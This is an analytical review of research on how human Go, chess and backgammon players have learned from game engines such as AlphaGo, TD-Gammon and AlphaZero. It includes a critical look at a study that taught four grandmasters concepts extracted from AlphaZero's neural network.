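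Access to engines is by far the simplest explanation for this pattern. Any other cause would have to have begun in early 2017, grown quarter by quarter, and helped young players more than older ones and Chinese and Korean players more than Japanese ones. Better training schemes for young Chinese and Korean players might explain most of this, but the younger group wasn't pulling ahead before Leela's release, so the schemes would have had to start working at just that time. Generational turnover doesn't fit either, because both teams compared players with themselves. The engine explanation still leaves open what players learned from the engines.

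### How much is opening memory?

If players had only memorised openings, the improvement should be large at the start of a game and vanish soon after. Choi and colleagues compared younger and older players over increasingly long stretches of the game and found that the younger players' extra gain did shrink. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, 0.179 over the first 60, 0.148 over the first 120 and 0.050 over the first 180, the last of which is too small to distinguish from zero.

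Because each of these figures includes the opening, they hide what happened later. For moves 61 to 120 alone, the average must be roughly

$$\frac{120 \times 0.148 - 60 \times 0.179}{60} \approx 0.12$$

The younger players kept more than half of their extra gain well into the middlegame, further than anyone can have memorised whole-board sequences, and lost it somewhere after move 120. This estimate is rough because the longer stretches leave out the shortest games, but few games end before move 120.

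Choi and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty. When the board is almost empty, players have the most options and can calculate the least, so they used to rely on conventional rules, and an engine's evaluations helped them most. Later, with more stones on the board, players can work out more for themselves. This explanation is plausible, because a player can learn from an engine that a certain corner position is worth more than she thought, but she can't acquire the search speed she needs to win a complicated fight at move 150.

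Memorisation may still well explain part of the gain, even in the middlegame. A player who knows the opening by heart reaches the middlegame with more time on her clock, and may play better because she can think for longer. Familiar corner positions may also help her.

In the opening, some of the detail fits memory at least as well as understanding. Younger players became 3.1 percentage points more likely than older ones to play the engine's first choice, but only 1.8 points more likely to play one of its top five. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, because players concentrate on the best move. But someone who had absorbed the engine's evaluation should also get better at finding good moves that aren't its favourite, whereas someone who memorises answers learns the favourite. (There is also a duller reason, which is that players already chose one of the top five more often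 and had less room to improve.)

A rough calculation suggests that something like three-fifths of the younger players' extra gain could come from exact matches with the engine's first choice, which players may have remembered or worked out, and the rest from better moves that weren't its first choice. If professionals matched the engine on about 40% of their moves, as they did in Shin and colleagues' data, the other 60% account for the whole average loss of 2.47 points, so each miss lost about 4.1 points on average. Turning an extra 3.1% of moves from average misses into matches would then reduce the average loss by about 0.13 points per move, out of the younger players' extra gain of 0.20.

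Shin and colleagues also found that some improvement remained after they excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice. This rules out pure copying of KataGo, but most professionals started with other engines. A move memorised from Leela Zero could be KataGo's second choice, in which case it would not be excluded and would look like independent judgement. The researchers also report improvement in every block of ten moves up to move 50, but professional games since 2016 have averaged about 219 moves, so this covers less than a quarter of an average game.

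Choi and colleagues found the largest gains in games between two young players and the smallest in games between two older ones. They interpret this as further evidence of learning, since both young players had probably studied with an engine. But preparation would also produce this pattern, because a player can use memorised moves only if her opponent plays into the same positions. Shin and colleagues have better evidence of learning, since they also found improvement just after an opponent had left KataGo's line.

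Memory is unlikely to explain all of these results. Preparation probably accounts for much of the gain in the first 30 moves, and better judgement for a good part of the remaining gain up to about move 120. Neither team has shown that professionals improved after that point in the game.

### New openings that everyone plays

After the match in Seoul, Lee Sedol said AlphaGo's style had made him wonder whether the moves he had known were the right ones. Cerioli and colleagues cite Bret Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) for the finding that professionals' openings changed most rapidly shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. We would expect this pattern if players adopted a limited set of better openings, whereas open-ended exploration prompted by engines should have kept the openings changing.

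Cerioli and colleagues also cite *The dual edges of AI* (2025), by the same four researchers as the study of 749,190 moves, as evidence that players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns. Something similar seems to happen in chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped chess players by how much AI feedback they had received and found that groups with more feedback played less varied openings, with a correlation of −0.59. Players who use AI feedback heavily may differ from other players in many ways, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the feedback narrowed anyone's choices.

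Shin and colleagues' finding that novelty increased is compatible with convergence, even if every player learned the same lessons from the same few engines. Their index compares each game with earlier ones, whereas diversity is measured by comparing players with one another. If the whole profession abandons its old openings for the same few new ones, its games can be unlike those of 2010 and still very like each other. The index also works on whole-board sequences, so a game can score as novel just by combining familiar patterns from the four corners in a new order.

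### More entangled games

Studies that compare human moves with an engine's can't easily distinguish a change in style from an improvement. Cerioli and colleagues measure style directly, by how strongly the fights on a Go board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. When tension is high, a player can't deal with each part of the board separately, because a stone in one corner can change what happens in the centre and along an opposite side. She has to keep several unsettled fights in mind at once.

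The calculation starts from KataGo's forecast of who will control each point at the end. The researchers divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are empty areas where the forecast is uncertain. Then they place an extra stone on a random empty point and record how the forecast changes around each group and in each zone. If the same test stones keep shifting the forecast for two of these items, the items depend on each other. The strength of the link between items $i$ and $j$ is

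$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\,\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\,\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the forecast for item $i$, and the bar means an average over several test stones. The exponential weakens links as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, over a typical range $L_0$ that shrinks as the board fills up. The factors $E_i$ and $E_j$ give more weight to groups close to capture and to zones with more points at stake.

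Tension is the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, of the table of all these links. If six groups form three separate pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair and none between pairs, $\lambda_1$ is 1, and adding more such pairs doesn't change it. If all six groups are linked to one another with strength 1, $\lambda_1$ is 5. Tension therefore depends much more on how interconnected the fights are than on how many there are. To compare periods, Cerioli and colleagues average the tension at each move across games and add up the averages for the first 200 moves.

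Tension in professional games stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–19 and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, professionals have played with only slightly less tension than Leela Zero. The researchers see this as a result of learning from AI. They point out that higher skill alone can't explain it, because tension falls as players improve from beginners to the highest amateur ranks.

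The early start is a problem for this interpretation. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with the first programs built on random simulation, such as Crazy Stone. But a program of that kind was still far below professional strength in 2015, and Choi and colleagues found no effect on move quality even then. Something else probably started the trend, perhaps a new generation of players or a change in the mix of tournaments, since the sample combines international cups with Japanese title matches. With only about 150 games in each four-year period, it is also hard to separate AI's contribution to the later peak from the earlier trend.

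Another difficulty is that the changes in professional play also distinguish weak players from strong ones. Today's professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, touch enemy stones more often and capture more. Beginners also fight at close quarters and capture a lot of stones, which gives them high tension. Professionals clearly haven't started to play like beginners, and they sit near the engines on a map of move distance and captures. But they moved closer to the engines on that map mainly because they capture more, which might partly reflect a taste for fighting that has little to do with whole-board coordination. Cerioli and colleagues therefore have good evidence that professional Go changed in the direction of the engines' style, but weaker evidence about why.

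If positions have become more entangled, studies of move quality may underrate what players have learned. A professional who makes as many mistakes as before, but in harder positions, has improved. Better openings have a similar effect, because they keep the game level for longer, and a mistake lowers win probability more in a level game.

Professional Go players still make large errors about twice as often as Go engines. Cerioli and colleagues compared 200 professional games played since 2016 with 200 games between tournament engines, counting moves that lost at least three points of territory by KataGo's estimate. They used only the part of each game before either side's win probability first passed 90%. Professionals made such errors on 4.4% of their moves and the engines on 2.1%. The engines ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so the gap between professionals and the strongest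 engines is probably wider. However, KataGo's estimates may favour engines built like it, and KataGo misjudges some positions.

The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but erred on 5–10% of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on nearly 15% between moves 170 and 190. Growing complexity, tiredness and shortage of time could all contribute. The near-perfect openings fit everything else known about training with engines. But Cerioli and colleagues didn't make the same count for games before 2016, so the later error rates could be an improvement, a decline or no change. The older game records still exist, and grading them in the same way would be the most direct test of whether engines have influenced play in the second half of the game.

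## Which machine ideas have chess and backgammon players adopted?

Backgammon and chess players have adopted a few specific ideas from machines. In most cases they already knew the move but had misjudged how good it was. Chess players have trained with programs since the late 1970s, long before programs were better than the best humans, so researchers can compare the effects of training with weak and strong programs.

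### A new opening in backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. A player can hit an opponent's checker that is alone on a point by landing on it, which sends it back to the start. For 30 years, nearly all experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to "slot", moving a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. They accepted a high risk of being hit for the chance to build a strong position quickly.

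Backgammon players gave up the slot, once a standard way to play a 1 in the opening, because of TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. Its creator, Tesauro (1995), reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis by the program in 1992. It showed that players did better to use the 1 to split their two rearmost checkers, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

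The analysis was a rollout, in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. A rollout gives a number for each move but no reason, so players changed their preference before they had an explanation. They were also following a program that was still slightly weaker than they were. In late 1991, its first version lost 13 points (a point is the basic stake for one game) over 51 games against Robertie and two other leading players.

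Tesauro explains why such a program could still rank moves well. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is too much for choosing between good moves. But the positions a player chooses between in one turn look very similar, so the network misjudged them all by about the same amount. If two moves are really worth 0.05 and 0.02 points and the network gives them 0.17 and 0.14, both estimates are 0.12 points too high, but the ranking is right. Players therefore had better reason to trust TD-Gammon's ranking of moves than its estimates of their value.

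TD-Gammon played both sides in the rollout, so the rollout was not an independent test of the program's choice. The tournament successes were independent evidence, but the first players to try the split were among the best in the world and might have won anyway.

Another of TD-Gammon's choices taught experts a more general lesson. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player, rolled a double 4 and used half of it to strengthen his block, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would instead have moved two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point, giving up the 21 point, which experts considered the better anchor (a safe point held on the opponent's side of the board). Its rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point. Experts concluded that the 17 point was a much better anchor in general than they had realised. That lesson applies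 in many positions, whereas the split helps with only three opening rolls.

TD-Gammon looked only two moves ahead, so its strength came mostly from how well it evaluated positions. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought its positional judgement far better than his own, but found that humans could still beat it in simple positions by calculating. This case favours human learners, because the machine's advantage came from knowledge rather than calculation.

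### Early chess computers as training partners

Experts could learn little about evaluating positions from the first chess computers, which played at best like amateurs. Access to them still raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, according to Gaessler and Piezunka's comparison of 19,285 Western and Soviet players from 1970 to 2000. That is enough to raise the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The Western advantage appeared after 1977, when the machines went on sale in Western Europe, and faded after 1989, when Soviet players began to get them, as expected if the computers caused it.

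Eleven rating points is probably an underestimate. The researchers know where players lived but not who used a computer, and a 1987 market survey estimated that only about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned one. In games between Western and Soviet players, access also raised the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, which is more than 11 rating points would suggest. The evidence from the moves is weaker, because players with access lost only slightly less per move compared with Stockfish's choices, and the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

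Some evidence suggests that practice against the computers caused the improvement. Early computers always opened the same way with White, so their owners usually played White. Western players' moves improved more with White (about 0.7 centipawns) than with Black (0.4), though the difference could be due to chance. Players in countries with fewer chess events also improved more, as we would expect if they used computers in place of human opponents.

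Players with access to computers encountered fewer human mistakes in training, and so benefited slightly less when an opponent made one. A serious mistake by the opponent raised their chance of winning by just under 30 percentage points, compared with 32 for players without access.

### Elite chess from 1985 to 2021

The best chess players could not learn from machines until stronger ones arrived. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves by three groups: each year's top 20 players, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65. Their main measure was an accuracy score, on which 100% means a player always chose moves the engine favoured.

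The top 20's accuracy rose with the strength of the best available engine (a correlation of 0.75). This is weak evidence, because anything else that rose over those 37 years, such as the number of games in chess databases, would also correlate with accuracy. The juniors provide better evidence, because their accuracy jumped around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet reached them in their formative years. But the internet also brought game collections and stronger human opponents, and the study can't separate their effects from those of the engines. The top 20 had no such jump. From 1995 to 2010, the share of their moves that matched the engine's choice rose by only about 2%.

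Memory may account for some of that. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first 10 moves of each game as known theory, but the technology site TechSpot reports that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences they have checked with an engine.

*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a conference abstract based on 2.8 million moves, reported that top players improved substantially when the neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero arrived in the late 2010s. The larger study found no such improvement. Accuracy among the top 20 and the juniors fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of faster time limits and the pandemic. The oldest group did improve, but it began improving before the new engines came out, and the change may only reflect better data.

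Chess players had less to gain from the new engines than Go players did. Older chess engines were already rated about 200 points above the best humans, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new ones added less than 30 points. Professional Go players went straight from programs far weaker than themselves to superhuman ones.

### The march of the rook's pawn

Even so, top players did start playing differently, and the best-documented change concerns the rook's pawn, which starts in front of the rook at the edge of the board. Players call the one on the king's side the h-pawn. *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Sadler and Regan based on access to AlphaZero's unpublished games, devotes a chapter to advancing this pawn. AlphaZero often pushed it from h2 to h6, close to Black's castled king.

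Players had long used the h-pawn in attacks, but they typically exchanged it for one of the pawns near the enemy king so that the rook could attack down the empty file. A pawn that stops on h6 keeps the file closed and has a slower effect. It guards g7, a square that Black's king or bishop often needs, for the rest of the game. AlphaZero used it to restrict the king even after the players had exchanged queens.

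Two games between Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, and Shakhriyar Mamedyarov show the change in practice. *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, by Carlsen's head analyst (Nielsen, 2019), describes both. In one, played at Shamkir in spring 2019, Mamedyarov had Black and could have pushed his h-pawn to h3, the mirror image of White's h6. He exchanged the pawn instead and attacked down the h-file, but Carlsen defended accurately and drew. Neither the commentators nor the players at the press conference discussed the push.

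Two months later in Stavanger, Carlsen had White and pushed his own h-pawn to h6 on move 15. Mamedyarov's bishop retreated to the corner on h8, where it was stuck and took a square from its own king. Black can try to break free in such positions by advancing the f-pawn, but this often exposes his king to a deadly check along the diagonal. Nielsen judges that Black could be a pawn up, facing no immediate threat, and still be strategically lost. Mamedyarov nevertheless managed to draw.

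The advance was already a familiar plan, but Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, writes that neural-network engines rate it much more highly than older engines did. He says its use against the Grünfeld Defence, an opening in which Black's bishop sits on g7, rose sharply in 2019, when top players were widely using the new engines.

*Game Changer* also offers a broader principle, king mobility, that helps explain the plan. Sadler and Regan counted the squares available to each king and found that AlphaZero seems to value this mobility more than traditional engines do. A pawn on h6 leaves the opponent's king fewer squares. The statistic means little late in a game, when the winner has nearly always restricted the loser's king, but the pattern also held in the opening. It describes how AlphaZero plays and doesn't show that its network uses anything like king mobility.

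Carlsen acted on the same principle against Levon Aronian in Zagreb in 2019. In a position where White had always castled on the king's side, behind a wall of pawns, he castled on the open queen's side, where his king had four free squares to the Black king's two. That game was also a draw.

Nielsen says it would be bold to call either the h6 plans or this way of castling better than the traditional ones. In the Shamkir game, Stockfish first rated the push to h3 poorly and then rated the position level, as it did after several other moves. A player who learns such ideas has more good plans to choose from and can set opponents harder problems, but an engine may rate the player's moves no higher. This could be why Bilalić and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. They could check whether opponents make more mistakes against players who adopt these plans.

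### Did AlphaZero change Carlsen's results?

Carlsen said in June 2019 that he had "become a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to establish the cause in a 2022 paper. They treat AlphaZero's introduction as a shock from outside chess, since DeepMind built the program for research and not in response to anything top players were doing. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas*, concludes that at least the highest-rated player in history, Carlsen, learned and adopted the program's new ideas, and that others may have too. Among these ideas, the economists emphasise the advance of the h-pawn.

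Carlsen and his analyst both say he adopted the idea, which makes it credible. Its effect on his results is much less certain. He went 125 games without a loss from July 2018 to October 2020, winning 42 of them. But when the streak began, DeepMind had released only ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. It published another 200 at the end of 2018, and *Game Changer* came out in January 2019. Bilalić and colleagues found that his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but slightly below his peak of 2012–13.

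The design has other weaknesses. Every top player could study the published games at the same time, so there is no unexposed group to compare Carlsen with. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, also appeared in 2018, and its influence would look the same as AlphaZero's. DeepMind held back the 200 games until Carlsen had defended his title that November. He no longer needed to hide his preparation after the match, so he might have started playing differently anyway.

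The economist Tyler Cowen, who discusses the paper on Marginal Revolution, adds a few smaller ideas, such as placing the queen in the corner behind a rook's pawn. He doubts that they explain much of Carlsen's 2019 form and thinks the internet has done far more for chess by finding good players. He guesses that AlphaZero's ideas barely improved overall move quality, which matches the larger study.

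### Principles and memorised lines

Some of what Carlsen took from AlphaZero was only a specific line to remember. In Stavanger he played Wesley So in an Armageddon game, a fast tie-break in which Black wins the match with a draw. On move 10 Carlsen sacrificed a pawn with an advance AlphaZero had found in a training game. The experimenters had forced AlphaZero into that opening, and it chose the sacrifice as the best option in a position it rated poorly. A player could hardly have deduced the move from a general rule about activity. The analysis in *Game Changer* runs to move 21 and depends on exact replies, so most of it became irrelevant when Wesley So declined the pawn at once. Carlsen got the draw he needed.

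Carlsen's game against Maxim Matlakov on the Isle of Man later that year is better evidence that he had learned a principle, because he applied AlphaZero's evaluation to a new position and had to find the moves himself. He followed an AlphaZero game in which White gives up a pawn for lasting pressure and then improves his position without hurrying. Matlakov deviated from that game on move 13. Carlsen kept to the plan, protecting his central pawn and letting Black have an advanced passed pawn, which had not hurt AlphaZero's position either. On move 21, according to Nielsen, he had the right plan but executed it wrongly, missing a quiet bishop move that would have given him a huge initiative. He still won, after Matlakov went wrong in a difficult position.

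Players can also draw the wrong principle from the games they happen to see. The first ten games DeepMind released were full of sacrifices and gave AlphaZero a reputation for aggression. Yet AlphaZero's preferred defence to the Ruy Lopez, one of the main openings, is the Berlin, which is famously solid.

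## Can grandmasters learn concepts found inside AlphaZero?

Carlsen and his analysts learned from AlphaZero by playing through its games, so they could only pick out ideas that a chess player already knows how to look for. To get around this limit, Schut and colleagues searched the program's neural network for concepts without deciding in advance what to look for, then taught some of them to four grandmasters. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves afterwards, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is the most direct test so far with players of this strength, but it is fairly weak evidence that they absorbed the concepts, because there was no control group and each grandmaster solved only a few puzzles.

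The team released a preprint in 2023, then gave a fuller account of the scores in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

### Finding a concept in the search

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, called activations. Layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers used, has 16,384 of them. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector $\mathbf{v}$, a list of the same length that gives each activation a weight. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For example, if only three activations had nonzero weights, of 2, 1 and −1, a position where those activations were 3, 0 and 1 would score 5.

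This assumes that the network stores concepts in a simple additive way. The assumption holds for many human concepts, since McGrath and colleagues detected them in AlphaZero's activations with similar methods. But the search would miss a concept stored in a more complicated way.

For a familiar concept such as king safety, researchers can collect positions that have it and positions that lack it, then look for weights that separate the two. Schut and colleagues did this to check that their method worked. This approach can't find a concept that nobody has named, so for new concepts they used AlphaZero's own search. If AlphaZero prefers one line because of a plan, some concept should be more present in the positions along that line than in those along a weaker one.

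Let $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ be the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}^-_t$ the activations at the same depth in a weaker one. The researchers then solve

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. The quantity $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. Keeping it small forces most of the weights to zero, which fits the researchers' requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.)

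For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

A pair of lines with ten positions each gives only ten conditions on 16,384 weights, and an enormous number of vectors will satisfy them. Schut and colleagues therefore add weaker lines that branch off later from the preferred one, each with its own conditions. The extra conditions help, but a vector could still meet a few dozen by coincidence. The researchers acknowledge that many of the vectors they found restate known ideas or apply to a single position. Whether the rest count as new concepts depends on how well the researchers filtered them.

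### Filtering for new and teachable concepts

The researchers looked for new ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. Whatever explains such a disagreement must have come late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. AlphaZero's games also gave more directions in layer 23, which feeds the policy, but the gap was smaller. The raw positions varied in nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. This suggests that the network represents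 something in AlphaZero's games that is missing from human ones, but it doesn't show that the extra directions are useful for playing chess.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar hint in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. A more mundane possibility is that those layers have dropped information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

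Schut and colleagues next tested whether a concept could be taught, using an earlier training snapshot of AlphaZero as the student. They chose the latest snapshot that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. These examples, called prototypes, are positions in which the same vector again scores higher along the preferred line than along a weaker one. The student then trained on some of the prototypes to reduce

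$$\sum_{x} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x), \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is a network's policy in position $x$ and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Finally, the researchers tested the student on prototypes it had not trained on. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The student networks learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student agreed with its teacher as often as a version of AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less.

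However, the students trained on a concept also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions, which shouldn't happen if the prototypes taught only that concept. The prototypes may partly just be good general training material, perhaps because they are harder than average, and the same could be true for human learners.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted a set of building blocks from the activations of human games and another from those of AlphaZero's games, and measured how well $k$ blocks of each kind could rebuild the concept vector:

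$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}^{\text{human}}_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}^{\text{AZ}}_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Here the $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the building blocks, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights on them. If the best human combination misses the vector by 0.30 and the best AlphaZero combination misses it by 0.25, the novelty is 0.05. A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every $k$ tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 survived the teaching test and 17 or 18 survived both.

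This is a lenient test of whether something is new to humans, because any positive difference is enough. The score also measures what people know only indirectly, through what they play. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid the positions where it works.

Passing the teaching test doesn't show that a person can learn a concept either, because the student has the same architecture as its teacher and learns by direct adjustment of its weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. An alien concept could pass both filters easily. Only a test on people could show whether they can learn the concepts found in AlphaZero.

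### Four grandmasters and their scores

The four grandmasters ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players, and all held or had held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers don't reveal which score belongs to which player.

In the first phase, each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three concepts (one grandmaster had four concepts), and had to choose a move and explain their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero preferred, but got no verbal explanation and were not told which concept each puzzle illustrated. The third phase was a test on four new puzzles per concept. They worked at home, with two hours each for the first and third phases and one hour for the second.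 Most of them therefore had about ten minutes per test puzzle and twenty minutes to study each concept.

Schut and colleagues marked a correct move as wrong if the grandmaster had played it for the wrong reason. This guards against lucky guesses, but it also means that somebody had to judge the grandmaster's reasoning.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
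| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

*PNAS* gives the last score as 7 of 15, but this may be a misprint for 7 of 16, which fits both the six-point gain listed beside it and the preprint's 44%. Either way, the group's score rose from 25% to a little under half.

Grandmaster 4's gain of one puzzle is not evidence of learning by itself. If a player's true success rate stayed at 40%, two such scores would typically differ by about two puzzles through luck. Grandmaster 1's result is harder to attribute to luck. If the two batches were equally hard and the player had learned nothing, the chance that all five solved puzzles would fall in the second batch is about 2%. But this is the best of four results, and at least one of four players is more likely to do this well by luck than any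 particular player is.

The grandmaster who started lowest gained the most, and the one who started highest gained the least. This could be real learning, since a player who starts at zero has more to learn. It could also be luck, since a player who does unusually badly on one test will tend to do better on the next, even without any training in between.

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. An average gain of 0.85 over 13 concepts is a total of 11 puzzles. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so eight rises, three ties and two falls with that total give a standard error of at least about 0.32.

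With the larger error, the plausible range for the average gain is at best about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept, compared with roughly 0.6 to 1.1 using the published figure. A cruder test, which ignores the size of the changes, gives even weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably more than luck, but it could be very small.

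### A bishop's detour

On the best-documented concept, a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one first-phase puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, where the bishop helps control the centre, as an ordinary chess manual would recommend. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

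This loses no time for White, because both sides have spent one extra move. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice, with the same player to move, except that Black's pawn stands on h6. Black's king will be slightly more exposed once it castles behind that pawn. Four moves after the bishop's first move, AlphaZero's line has White give up the queen, conventionally worth nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

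In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move. Five moves later, White opens up the position by pushing a pawn from in front of its own king and letting Black capture it. The grandmaster missed this plan too, and afterwards called the queen move useful but the pawn push "not natural". According to Schut and colleagues, both plans improve the placement of White's pieces and prepare an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They admit it may not be clear what makes these two examples a single concept.

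They also compared the vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Both ideas are very general, and knowing only that AlphaZero's plan involved space would not help a player find the bishop move.

In the Lichess post, the author doubts that the grandmasters lacked the concept, since strong players already know about provoking a pawn into a weakening advance. He or she thinks they often spot such ideas but reject them because they miss a critical move in the variations or weigh competing ideas wrongly. In the bishop puzzle, White's advantage in the main line depends on finding a queen sacrifice four moves ahead and judging the resulting position correctly. That takes a lot of calculation, and players don't get better at calculating by looking at AlphaZero's answers for an hour.

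The post also gives a simpler reason for the detour. The pawn on h6 makes advancing the f-pawn, one of Black's natural plans, less effective. A player could learn to choose the bishop move for this reason without seeing the sacrifice, so it is hard to know what a grandmaster who solved the later puzzles had learned.

### Seeing the move and choosing another

The grandmasters' comments partly support the Lichess author. Schut and colleagues report that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. In those cases they had thought of the move but had not recognised that it was better than the alternatives. Backgammon players in the 1980s similarly knew they could split their rear checkers, but underrated the move.

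If only the final move is scored, a grandmaster who recognises the concept but miscalculates gets zero, the same as one who never considered the idea. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a measure that would separate the two. In its example, a model teaches someone a superhuman chess concept through examples and quizzes, and researchers then ask the learner to predict whether the concept is present in new positions. The grandmaster who miscalculated would do well on this test. Schut and colleagues could have run a version of it, because their vectors already measure how strongly a concept is present.

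Grandmasters didn't learn some of the other concepts. In the preprint's example of a failure, AlphaZero advances the pawn on the left edge of the board to the fourth row. The move captures nothing and gives no check, so a player has little reason to consider it without already suspecting that the pawn matters. With only four puzzles before and four after, nobody can tell whether the grandmaster couldn't learn the concept or was unlucky with the puzzles. Schut and colleagues also concede that some of the puzzles were not very instructive.

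In at least one case, the problem was the scoring. AlphaZero's answer was the pawn move g4, which leads to a draw, and a grandmaster objected that it was the wrong choice in practice. A person may prefer a move that is no better against perfect play but gives a tired or hurried opponent more chances to go wrong. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learns to play optimally, while people play to beat a particular opponent. The grandmaster's answer could have been the better one against a human, but Schut and colleagues counted it as a failure to learn.

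This affects the size of the scores more than the direction of the change, since the same rule applied before and after. But a score of 42% doesn't imply bad moves in the other 58% of puzzles. Using Stockfish to estimate how much each answer lost would have separated near misses from real mistakes.

### Did the concepts cause the improvement?

Even if the gain is more than luck, the grandmasters may have learned what kind of answer to expect rather than the concepts themselves. By the end of the study phase, each had seen at least a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero's answer was often a quiet, surprising move. Looking harder for strange moves might be enough to solve a few more puzzles, especially for the grandmaster who had solved none in the first test.

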